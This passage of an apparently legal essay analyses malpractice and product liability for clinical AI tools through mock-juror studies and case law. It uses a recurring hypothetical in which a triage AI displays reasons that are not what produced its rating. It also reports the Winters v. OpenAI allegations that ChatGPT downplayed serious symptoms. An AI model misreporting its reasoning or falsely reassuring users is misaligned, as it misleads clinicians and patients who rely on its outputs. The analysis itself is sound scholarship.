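The closest decided case is the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018). Melissa Sotillo, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, was treating Michelle Skounakis for weight loss using a software program designed by the company Dr. G's. After almost six months, Skounakis had stopped losing weight, and Sotillo followed the program in prescribing the thyroid drug Cytomel. Skounakis had already been taking phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant. She died of a blocked coronary artery within 15 days of the new prescription.

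Her husband sued Sotillo, her practice and Dr. G's. His medical expert, the cardiologist Bruce Decter, blamed the combination of the two drugs. The trial court refused to admit Decter's opinions, partly because he was not qualified to judge Sotillo's work as a general practitioner and partly because he was not a software expert. That left the husband without the expert evidence he needed, and the defendants won summary judgment.

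The appeal court reversed and sent the case back for trial. It held only that Decter was qualified to testify and had given enough support for his opinions. He did not need to understand the software, because he was criticising the drugs it recommended, which a practising physician can judge. The court did not decide whether Sotillo or Dr. G's had been negligent, or whether following the program could excuse a physician. The opinion is unpublished, so it binds only the parties.

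The opinion applies to AI rationales only by analogy, because it describes a computer program that endorsed a combination of drugs and does not mention AI or displayed reasons. Still, the evidence against Sotillo resembles what a physician who relied on an AI tool might face. Decter's criticisms were that Sotillo had not taken a full history or done a full physical examination, that Skounakis's body mass index was below the consent form's threshold of 30, and that Sotillo did not know about Cytomel's boxed warning against use for weight loss. She could have avoided all three without knowing how the program worked.

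Charles Weiss, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, predicts in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (2018) that courts would hold a physician in Sotillo's position to a nondelegable duty to exercise proper medical judgment, meaning one she could not hand over to a program. On that view, the reasons on the chest-pain screen could help explain her decision, but the decision would still have to be medically sound.

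The holding on expert evidence could also keep unfaithful rationales out of court. An emergency physician could testify that the man should have stayed for repeat tests. Proving that the anxiety note drove the rating would take a second expert and a lot of money. If the malpractice claim looks strong without that evidence, the patient's lawyer has little reason to pay for it.

### Bernstein's mock jurors

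Because there are so few real cases to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. The best-known work is by Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues. They published their first study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that they recruited 1,334 American adults aged 18 to 89 whose primary language was English.

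The study used two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told how often the AI makes mistakes.

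Results for the brain bleed come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and from Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI also found no bleed, and participants saw its false omission rate | about 33% |
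| AI flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed | 72.9% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's "all clear" results that are wrong. Participants were also less likely to side with the patient when they learned the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's alarms that are false. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and that learning its error rates corrects this.

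The share of mock jurors who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when a radiologist overruled a correct AI alarm than when there was no AI. The chest-pain physician instead accepted a wrong reassurance, so the closest comparison is the case where the AI and the radiologist made the same mistake. The AI's agreement seems to be a weak defense there, since 50% of jurors still sided with the patient. That is only about six points lower than with no AI, and with at most about 270 people in each condition, the gap could be chance.

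Evidence of the tool's error rate might help the physician more. If the hospital knew how often patients the tool rated low-risk turned out to have heart attacks, the defense could use that number to show that even a good tool misses some heart attacks. But the number could hurt the defense if it was high and the physician knew it.

### Reading the scan twice

In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues kept the AI's finding the same and changed what the radiologist did. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives a clot-dissolving drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

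In the version of the case given to 142 participants, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the version given to another 140, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. In the first group, 106 people (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 (52.9%) in the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

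The lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study, so the second reading may have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Mock jurors may have given credit for the extra effort of a second reading or for forming an independent opinion before seeing the AI's, but it is unclear which. It is also unknown, as AJMC (2026) points out, whether double reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality too. That situation is the closest to the chest-pain case.

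Xu and colleagues recommended, for a medical reason, that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Clinicians seem to have a legal incentive to do the same. A court might want a record of that first opinion, so an emergency physician would have to write one down for each patient with chest pain before the AI's rating appeared.

### Following and rejecting treatment advice

Other researchers have studied AI advice about treatment, where more than one answer may be defensible. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated that experiment and extended it to Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), using responses collected in 2023 and 2024.

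Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The average ratings were:

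| AI's advice and physician's decision | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Rejecting standard advice got the lowest rating in every group. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference to the rating. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would punish physicians for following unusual AI advice, and these results give that worry little support. The German physicians rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. Their ratings matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions are often decisive.

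The differences are modest, at most about three-quarters of a point, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also told participants that the treatment had caused the harm, which a real patient would have to prove. Attention checks and other exclusion rules removed nearly half of the American participants, leaving 1,202 of 2,291.

The results suggest that accepting the AI's advice is unlikely in itself to count against the chest-pain physician, particularly if sending such patients home is normal practice. That fits Bernstein's finding that jurors are hardest on physicians who overrule the AI.

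### What these juries did not see

None of these experiments varied the reasons an AI displayed. Bernstein and colleagues varied the AI's finding, its error rate and the radiologist's routine, and Tobia and Tacconelli varied the AI's advice and the physician's response.

An unfaithful rationale could make jurors more or less likely to hold the physician liable. They might forgive a physician who checked two true and reassuring facts, especially after an expert showed that the software had used something else. They might also blame the physician for sending a man with chest pain home because of a computer's explanation. An experiment could test this by giving mock jurors the chest-pain case with no displayed reasons, faithful reasons or unfaithful reasons, and telling some of them before they vote that the reasons were false.

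Even if these participants perfectly matched a jury pool, their task would still differ from a jury's. They read short summaries and answered alone. In a real trial, experts for each side would argue about the standard of care, the judge would instruct the jury on the law, and the jurors would deliberate. The percentages are better evidence of which facts influence ordinary people than of how often physicians would lose. They may still affect settlements, since lawyers deciding whether to settle have to guess what a jury would do.

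### Defensive medicine and what physicians want from explanations

The risk of liability can change how physicians work even if they never lose in court. Defensive medicine is care that physicians give or avoid giving to reduce their legal risk, such as ordering extra tests or referring difficult patients elsewhere. Bernstein told Bettelheim that radiologists might order unnecessary follow-up scans when an AI flags something they consider harmless. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a co-author of both of Bernstein's studies, says that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone bears the cost.

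That pressure is uneven because a physician has a lot to fear from a jury after ignoring an alarm, but very little after ignoring a reassurance and ordering another blood test. In the chest-pain case, defensive medicine would have protected the patient. But ordering another test for every patient with a low rating would make the tool nearly pointless.

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, studied how such worries affect what physicians want from AI explanations. They interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians, for about an hour each. The physicians imagined choosing a drug dose with help from an AI system built into the patient's electronic record. The interviewers asked about confidence and mistakes without mentioning the law, to avoid steering the answers.

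Several of the physicians' answers closely fit the chest-pain case. They worried that errors in the record would lead to bad recommendations, and that in a busy hospital they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision. They considered their own clinical judgment the best protection for patients and themselves. They were less sure how an AI system would change their other precautions, such as what to write in the chart and how to alert colleagues to a possible error.

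Mansi and Riedl conclude that a recommendation should come with information that helps physicians manage risk, including how their notes and any requests for an audit might later figure in a lawsuit. Their study was small and concerned an imaginary system, and physicians often misjudge their legal risk. Still, physicians' wish for this information is understandable, though it is different from wanting a faithful rationale. A physician who mainly needs something sensible to write in the chart could be satisfied with "normal ECG, normal blood test". Worrying about a lawsuit won't help that physician tell faithful reasons from merely plausible ones unless someone has tested the tool.

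### The clinician as a "liability sink"

In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue that clinicians could absorb unwanted liability as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. In the usual design, the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or replaces it. The clinician had no part in producing the recommendation and may not know, for example, that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, but remains legally responsible for the final decision. The lead author, Tom Lawton, is head of clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford and declared as a competing interest that he could become a liability sink himself.

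Their argument is mostly practical. In England, a patient who sues the developer must identify a defect in an opaque system and pay for the expertise to prove it. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and if it succeeds, the employer usually pays. But the employer is liable for the clinician's actions only if the clinician is found to be at fault. A clinician who loses can seek a contribution from the developer, but must prove that the developer was liable, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

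American law has some of the same features. Mark Hall, who helped draft the new restatement, acknowledges that much of it assumes one provider treating one patient, although teams provide much of the care in hospitals. In *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, Hall explains that courts treat each professional's responsibility separately. Public opinion may add to the problem. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

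There is still a good case for leaving responsibility with the clinician. In the chest-pain story, only the physician could talk to the man, notice that he looked unwell and order another test. If a plausible AI explanation fully excused physicians, they would have less reason to do any of that. Patients would also lose their most practical claim, and many could not afford to sue a software company instead.

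This argument is strongest for mistakes that a careful clinician could have caught. It is much weaker for the anxiety note, because legal pressure could not have helped the physician find it. Liability can still discourage physicians from treating the displayed reasons as evidence. That may be worthwhile, but it amounts to telling them to ignore a feature that the developer designed and the hospital gave them.

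In principle, negligence law already avoids the worst unfairness, because the physician's liability depends on whether the two normal results justified the discharge, not on how the tool reached its rating. The mock juries give reason to doubt that verdicts would follow this rule, since half of the participants blamed a radiologist who made the same error as the AI. But 56% blamed the radiologist when there was no AI, so a large part of the blame was unrelated to the AI.

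Berz takes a position between the two, in which the clinician remains the accountable decision-maker but those who design, approve and endorse a tool share the burden of justifying its use. This would suit the chest-pain case fairly well. The physician would answer for the decision to discharge, and the hospital or the developer would have to account for the low rating and the reasons displayed with it.

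Lawton and colleagues prefer to change the tools. Instead of recommending a decision, an AI system might show the likely results of each option or highlight the data that most influenced its output. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions in which they have "genuine understanding and agency". But this design would make the problem worse if the highlighted data were not what drove the output. The chest-pain physician would see no rating to question, only a normal ECG and a normal blood test presented as the most influential data, and would be fully responsible for a decision based on them.

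## Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and the learned intermediary rule

Whether or not the physician is liable, the man with chest pain may want to hold the developer liable for the reasons the AI tool displayed. If he claims failure to warn, the developer may raise the learned intermediary rule, under which a maker of prescription drugs or devices need not warn the patient if it adequately warns the clinician. No court is known to have applied the rule to an AI tool's rationale, so lawyers on both sides would have to argue by analogy.

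### Two polio vaccine cases

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within a month he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. Health officials put the vaccine's risk at less than one case per million doses. But they expected only about one adult in a million to catch polio naturally in a season, so a sensible adult could have refused the vaccine. Davis never had the chance to weigh these risks, because the town had no doctor, the pharmacist giving the vaccine had not read the warning packed with it, and the posters did not mention any risk. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1968), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Wyeth should have made sure a warning reached Davis himself.

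Seven years after Davis's vaccination, a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave Wyeth's vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who then developed paralytic polio. The nurse had read the package warning, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents. A jury awarded the family $200,000. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), now a standard citation for the learned intermediary rule, the Fifth Circuit accepted that the maker of a prescription drug normally has to warn only the prescribing physician, who makes "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative".

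Wyeth still lost, because it had reason to know that county clinics gave the vaccine "assembly line" fashion, often with nobody to make that individual judgment. The usual reason for warning only a physician therefore did not apply. This reasoning could help a patient's lawyer in a case about AI.

### Why courts adopted the rule

The Washington Supreme Court's *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2022) gives three main justifications for the rule:

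- Physicians use independent judgment, based on what they know about both the drug and the patient.
- Patients rely on that judgment, and can't legally get a prescription drug without it.
- Physicians are better placed than makers to explain the risks. They can understand a technical label and relate it to a patient's medical history, which the maker does not know.

Courts also want to protect the relationship between physician and patient, according to *The Learned Intermediary Rule*, a commentary by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers.

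Every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico accept some version of the rule. Its details vary, and in Colorado and three other states only an intermediate appeals court has adopted it, as Reed Smith found in a survey of state law. Only New Jersey makes an exception for drugs that companies advertise directly to the public.

### David Dearinger's stroke

In January 2018 David Dearinger had a brain haemorrhage less than two hours after taking Cialis, an erectile dysfunction drug made by Eli Lilly. The haemorrhage left him permanently disabled. He and his wife sued Lilly in federal court in Washington State, claiming that the company had not adequately warned of the risk of stroke. Lilly replied that it had warned his physician. Dearinger argued that a company that advertises to patients should have to warn them too, and the federal judge asked the Washington Supreme Court whether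 state law required this.

In June 2022 the Washington Supreme Court held that the learned intermediary rule has no exception for prescription drugs advertised directly to consumers. Dearinger's supporters had cited two medical journal articles as evidence that advertising changes how physicians prescribe, but the court was not persuaded. It reasoned that state law requires physicians to use independent judgment, and that a patient whose physician fails to do so can sue for malpractice. One justice agreed with the result but doubted that all physicians understand complex drug information better than all patients.

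The answer did not end the case, because the rule only determines whom the maker must warn. Lilly would still be liable if its warning to physicians was inadequate and this caused the stroke. Dearinger lost the warning claims on causation in December 2023, when the federal judge ruled that there was no evidence a different warning would have changed the prescribing decision, as Bloomberg Law's *Eli Lilly Shakes Off Nearly All Claims in Cialis Stroke Lawsuit* (2023) reports.

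The appeal depended on two physicians' testimony. Dr Bardin, a urologist, had prescribed 20 mg pills in 2007 and switched Dearinger to a daily 5 mg dose in 2015. Dr Horst, his primary care physician, renewed the 5 mg prescription in March 2017. Dearinger testified that he stopped taking the pills Horst prescribed soon afterwards. According to another defense firm's account, Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026), he took one of the old 20 mg pills on the day of the stroke.

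Bardin testified that a stronger warning would not have changed his decision to prescribe Cialis. Horst testified that he would not have prescribed it to someone with Dearinger's family history of brain haemorrhage. On March 20, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling for Lilly in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company*. The judges explained that, under Washington law, a patient must show that the prescribing physician would have treated the product differently with a stronger warning and so avoided the harm. Bardin would not have done so, and although Horst might have, he had not prescribed the 20 mg pill. The judges predicted that Washington's courts would not require drug makers to warn every physician who treats a patient.

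The Dearingers had represented themselves. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the trial judge had been wrong to refuse them a lawyer, but concluded that, given the testimony, the error made no difference. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts. In June 2026 Justice Elena Kagan gave the couple until August 17 to ask the U.S. Supreme Court to review it.

### *Himes v. Somatics* and the patient's choice

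Michelle Himes had severe depression that at least nine drugs had failed to relieve. Her physician, Raymond Fidaleo, gave her electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which uses an electric current to induce a seizure, 26 times. She alleges that it caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the machine, never warned Fidaleo of those risks. Nothing in his testimony suggested that a stronger warning would have stopped him from recommending ECT. In 2021 a federal trial court ruled against her for much the same reason that Dearinger later lost.

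In June 2024, however, the California Supreme Court's *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* gave patients another way to prove causation. They can show that the physician would have passed on the stronger warning, and that an objectively prudent person in the patient's position would then have declined the treatment even though the physician still recommended it. The court reasoned that the final decision about treatment belongs to the patient, and that informed consent law would be unnecessary if only the physician's decision mattered.

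The patient's statement that she would have refused is not enough, because hindsight could distort it. Jurors should consider the severity of the illness, the alternatives, how established the treatment was and how much it was likely to help. The judges accepted that a prudent person would rarely refuse a last resort that a physician thinks necessary to save the patient's life.

Himes's claims went back to the trial court, which sent the causation question to a jury in October 2024. Fidaleo had testified that he would include any such warnings in his consent form, and there was evidence that Himes could have tried individual therapy. Drug & Device Law Blog's *California District Court Punts on Learned Intermediary Causation Post-Himes* (2024), which takes the defense side, objects that nobody had offered her individual therapy, so a prudent person in her position would not have known about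 it. This objection is not very convincing, because the California Supreme Court expects physicians to discuss other treatments when they explain a risk.

Plaintiffs who reach a jury can still lose. According to his lawyers at Wisner Baum, Jeffrey Thelen sued Somatics in Florida after nearly 100 ECT treatments, and the jury found that the company had failed to warn but that this failure had not caused his injuries. Bloomberg Law's *ECT Patient’s Bid to Revive Brain Damage Suit Fails at 11th Cir* (2025) reports that his appeal failed in September 2025.

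Few other state supreme courts have directly considered the argument that succeeded in *Himes*. Decisions in Mississippi, New Jersey and Ohio suggest that only the physician's choice counts, while decisions in Texas and Utah suggest that the patient's may too.

California's test might have helped Dearinger. Erectile dysfunction is not life-threatening, and a prudent man with a family history of brain haemorrhage could well refuse a pill with a clear warning about strokes. But Dearinger would still have needed evidence that Bardin would have passed the warning on to him.

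### What a better warning would have changed

Suppose an adequate warning in the chest-pain case would have told physicians that the displayed reasons often do not match what produced the rating, and that they should not treat them as support for it. A court would ask what would have happened if the physician had received that warning.

| The physician's likely response to the warning | Washington's test in *Dearinger* | California's test in *Himes* |
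|---|---|---|
| Keep the man for repeat tests | The patient can prove causation | The patient can prove causation |
| Recommend discharge, but tell him the displayed reasons are unreliable | The claim fails | The patient can prove causation if a prudent person would have stayed |
| Recommend discharge and tell him nothing | The claim fails | The claim fails |

The answer depends heavily on the physician's testimony, and the physician has mixed motives. The best malpractice defense is that the two normal results justified the discharge on their own. That defense also implies that a warning about the tool would have changed nothing, which helps the developer. If the jury then finds that a competent physician would have kept the patient for more tests, the patient may be able to collect only from the physician. A physician who instead testifies that the displayed reasons settled the decision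 helps the patient's case against the developer, but admits trusting a computer's explanation. The patient's lawyer would want to know which account to expect before deciding whom to sue.

Training on AI did not stop the Pakistani physicians from being misled, so a developer could argue that a general caution would not have changed the discharge. In the trial of behavioural nudges, though, on-screen cues about reliability helped. Software, unlike a drug label, can show a warning at the moment of the decision, so the patient could argue that an adequate warning had to appear next to the low rating instead of in a manual.

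Under the California test, the physician might have told the man that the software rated him as low risk, that its reasons were unreliable and that he could wait a few hours for another blood test. Many sensible people would wait, but it would be hard to prove that a busy physician would have mentioned the software at all, since there is no consent form for going home. The judges in *Himes* also limited their test to prescription drugs and medical devices, so it may not cover the software.

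The physician may never have seen the warning. Somatics's lawyer argued that Fidaleo had not read anything the company sent him, and the California Supreme Court left open whether that would defeat a claim. The same could easily happen with AI tools, since the developer may send its documentation to the hospital department that installs the software. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Horst could also lead a court to disregard a triage nurse's testimony if the nurse would have acted on the warning but the discharging physician would not.

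### Whether the physician can do the intermediary's job

The rule depends on the physician being able to weigh the danger, and the chest-pain physician could not see that the rationale was unfaithful. Xu argues that generative AI reverses the clinician's usual advantage in expertise, because the clinician is less able than the developer to detect when a language model has fluently fabricated its evidence. *Beyond Automation* likewise argues that the comparison with drugs is strained when an individual clinician can't realistically verify how the system behaves.

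A developer could reply that physicians often deal with risks they can't see in the individual patient. No doctor could have predicted which adults would get polio from the vaccine, but a doctor who knew the rate could have weighed the risk. Similarly, if a developer disclosed that the displayed reasons failed a deletion test in 40% of cases, a physician could not tell whether the reasons shown for a particular patient would fail, but could stop treating displayed reasons as evidence. This reply is good only if the developer has measured the problem, because otherwise it has no rate to give the physician to weigh.

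The patient could also cite *Reyes*, where Wyeth lost because it had reason to know that nobody would make an individual judgment about the vaccine. If a developer knows that hurried clinicians routinely accept its ratings, perhaps it should not be able to rely on their judgment either. But a physician examined the man with chest pain, and there was no physician at either polio clinic. The Washington judges were shown evidence that advertising influences physicians and still presumed that physicians use independent judgment. They might respond to evidence of automation bias in the same way, leaving the patient to sue the physician.

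*A New Intermediary* (2025), a commentary by defense lawyers at Winston & Strawn, suggests that the rationale for the rule is stronger when an AI system and a physician make the same recommendation. This would be reasonable if they had reached it independently, but a physician who has already read the AI's low rating and two reassuring reasons isn't giving an independent second opinion.

### What the rule leaves open

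Even if the rule applies, it protects only a developer that gave clinicians an adequate warning. In California, a patient suing in strict liability must show that the risk was known, or could have been known from the best scientific knowledge generally available when the maker sold the product. Published tests of unfaithful rationales would help prove this. In *Davis*, Wyeth had no duty to warn until the danger became apparent, but it certainly had one by the time Davis took the vaccine, six months after the Surgeon General's first report.

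A developer would probably point to a licence term or manual telling clinicians to use their own judgment. A jury usually decides whether a warning is adequate, and such a term does not disclose that the reasons on the screen may not be the tool's actual reasons. California law does not require warnings about risks the medical profession already knows, so the developer could also argue that physicians know language models make things up. But physicians can know that in general without knowing that this tool rated a patient on one factor and displayed two others. The RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would shield developers that make specified disclosures.

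The rule is also no defense to a claim that the tool was defectively designed. The Fifth Circuit regarded the polio vaccine as unavoidably unsafe because the live virus that made it effective also carried the risk, so a warning was the only protection left. A developer would struggle to make the same argument about an unfaithful rationale, since the tool could display its rating without any reasons. The developer might reply that physicians won't use a tool that gives no reasons, but that argument is at least as much commercial as medical.

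Some courts bring the intermediary into design claims. In *Cavanaugh v. Stryker* (2020), a Florida appeals court said that if jurors judge a complex medical product by what its users expect, they should consider the health professional's expectations, not the patient's. Reed Smith cites the case in support of manufacturers, but it might help the patient in a case about an AI rationale, because a physician who reads "normal ECG, normal blood test" under a low rating would naturally expect those results to have produced the rating.

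It is also uncertain whether the rule covers hospital software. Colorado's appeals court applied it to a surgically implanted device that was available only to physicians and by prescription, and whose risk the doctor could reduce by following the warnings. Delaware's highest court stressed that patients could not get a drug or restricted device without a physician's order. Nobody prescribed the chest-pain tool to the man. But *Himes* involved a machine that physicians operate rather than something the patient takes home, and the man could not have used the hospital's tool without hospital staff.

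Even if the rule does not apply, a seller must normally warn the foreseeable users of its product, and the user of the chest-pain tool is the physician. The argument would still be largely about what the developer should have told clinicians, as it was in *Lowe v. Cerner*, a case about hospital software. The bigger difference may be in proving causation, because courts developed their focus on the physician's decision in cases about prescription products.

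### Etkin and Joralemon's two pathways

In their June 2026 article, Etkin and Joralemon distinguish AI whose advice reaches patients through a clinician from AI that advises patients directly. For software built into a hospital's records system, they think the learned intermediary rule may still protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims, because the physician judges the advice before it reaches the patient. They acknowledge that other scholars doubt whether a physician can judge the advice when the system's reasoning is opaque. When a chatbot advises a patient directly, there is no intermediary, so the rule's justification disappears. They consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or some other theory would then apply to the developer.

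The learned intermediary rule is a plausible defense to the chest-pain patient's warning claim if the developer adequately warned clinicians that displayed reasons could be unfaithful. If the developer failed to disclose a problem it should have known about, the physician's involvement does not excuse that failure, although the patient must still prove causation.

Etkin and Joralemon are more concerned that, as chatbot advice becomes more common, a physician who does not ask patients about it might fall below the standard of care. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medications because of it. Hospitals already expect clinicians to ask what patients are taking, but that question may miss a drug that a patient has stopped or is considering on a chatbot's advice. Etkin and Joralemon recommend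 adding a short question at intake and recording the reasons for accepting or rejecting AI advice, whether it comes from the patient or the hospital's own tools.

### *Winters v. OpenAI*

Scott Winters, the former pastor suing OpenAI over a blood clot in his lung, had no clinician checking what ChatGPT told him. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of his complaint in *AI in Health Care* (2026), he began consulting the chatbot about chronic health problems in June 2024. He alleges that it diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and gave him a personal recovery plan. He also alleges that it repeatedly told him his dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious. His physicians attributed the July 2025 clot to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice.

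The suit, filed in San Francisco in July 2026, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its eight claims include defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorised practice of medicine. Winters seeks damages and wants the court to order OpenAI to destroy or withdraw GPT-4o, the model he used, and to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

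The court has grouped the case with other suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. No ruling on Winters's claims is known as of December 2026. Related suits include *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, over a student who died after ChatGPT gave him information about drug interactions and doses. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one invented a licence number.

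*Davis* and *Reyes* support the idea that OpenAI had to warn Winters himself, since nobody with medical training stood between him and the chatbot. The company displayed disclaimers, but he alleges they faded as his conversations went on. He also points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4o had identified emotional overreliance as a risk before he was hurt.

Winters would still have to show that a better warning would have made a difference, perhaps by sending him to a doctor sooner. The court in *Himes* did not say whether its prudent-person test applies to other products. If it does not, Winters's own account of what he would have done could carry more weight, despite the court's concern about hindsight.

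## Lowe v. Cerner and the duty to warn clinicians about software

The Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) is probably the most useful American appeal ruling on what a developer must tell clinicians. Michael Taylor suffered brain damage, and his grandmother sued the software company. A misleading screen may have helped to cause the injury even though Taylor, unlike Scott Winters, had clinicians between himself and the software: a surgeon, an anaesthesiologist and ward nurses. The screen misreported what the system was doing, as a misleading AI rationale can, but Cerner's software was an ordinary system for entering medical orders, not AI, so the ruling applies to AI rationales only by analogy.

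### The order for oxygen monitoring

On April 5, 2016, Alexandria Booth removed Taylor's gall bladder at Virginia Hospital Center. He was 25 and had sleep apnea, so she wanted him on continuous pulse oximetry as he recovered. A sensor, usually on a finger, tracks the oxygen in the patient's blood, and an alarm wakes the patient and alerts staff if the level falls too low. The order went wrong in five steps:

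1. Booth entered it at 4:34 p.m., and the order screen filled in that time as the start.
2. From drop-down menus she chose "daily" for the frequency and "once" for the recurrence.
3. Choosing "once" triggered a default start of 10:00 the next morning. The hospital had set that default to fit the times when its pharmacy filled medication orders.
4. The order screen went on showing 4:34 p.m. Cerner had fixed this feature in the code, so the hospital could not change it.
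5. The order moved to a list of unsigned orders, as the last of 30. Its entry there gave the real start time, but the list displayed the details of only the first few orders, and Booth would have had to scroll across several screens to see the rest. The software let her sign all 30 at once, and she did.

Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously that night. Nurses found his vital signs normal at 5:01 a.m. and missed the next check, due around 9:00. At about 10:30 Booth found him unresponsive. Lack of oxygen had damaged his brain, and he can no longer walk or bathe on his own. Both sides agreed that continuous monitoring would have prevented the injury.

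Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled a malpractice claim against the hospital and Booth's employer. She also sued Cerner for $50 million, claiming negligent design and failure to warn. The trial judge granted Cerner summary judgment. In November 2022 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, reversed by two votes to one and sent both claims back for trial.

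The judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Lowe, so they held only that a jury could find for her. Their opinion is unpublished and does not bind later courts. No verdict or settlement after the remand is known, and it is unclear whether any jury heard the evidence.

### Voluntary standards and users' expectations

In Virginia, a patient can show that a design was inadequate by pointing to government safety standards, industry standards or the reasonable expectations of consumers. Cerner's software had passed a federal certification programme for health technology, and the trial judge rejected other standards partly because they were not part of that programme. The appeal judges disagreed. A patient needs only one of the three, so meeting the government's standard did not defeat a claim based on an industry standard.

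Lowe's experts relied on two voluntary usability standards. Ross Koppel, a professor of biomedical informatics, used NIST 7804, a protocol from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for checking whether the screens of health-record software lead users to make mistakes. Koppel classified the order screen's fault under the protocol's heading "Inadequate Feedback About Automation", because nothing on the screen showed Booth that the software had selected another start time. Peter Elkin, a physician and informatics professor, used a standard from HIMSS, a non-profit health technology organisation. It calls for "forgiveness", meaning cautions that help prevent errors and easy ways to recover from them.

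Cerner argued that both standards were too generic to create a duty. The court contrasted this case with two earlier ones in which experts had failed. In the first, the expert criticised a convertible's roof latch by citing an engineering principle that applied to every car part. In the second, the expert said a ladder needed extra bracing, which industry standards did not require, and had never tested the ladder against those standards. Koppel and Elkin, by contrast, had applied specific usability standards to specific screens. The court did not decide whether their testimony was reliable enough to admit, because the trial judge had not yet ruled on that.

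Lowe also had enough evidence of what users as a class would reasonably expect. One user's surprise doesn't prove that, but Booth could compare Cerner's software with a competitor's, which she had used at another medical center without encountering the problem. Koppel also cited published research, including a study of an ordering system in which a "daily" drug dose defaulted to 8:00 a.m., so an order placed at 3:00 p.m. would go wrong.

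### Several causes of one injury

The trial judge had faulted Lowe's experts for not ruling out the hospital, Booth and the nurses as causes. The appeal judges held that Virginia law does not require this. An injury can have several proximate causes, and each negligent party is liable for it. Lowe had to show only that the injury would not have happened without Cerner's negligence.

Cerner could still avoid liability by proving a superseding cause, meaning someone else's later negligence that entirely displaced its own. It would have to prove that its conduct had not contributed "in the slightest degree" to the injury. An act would not qualify if Cerner's negligence had set it in motion.

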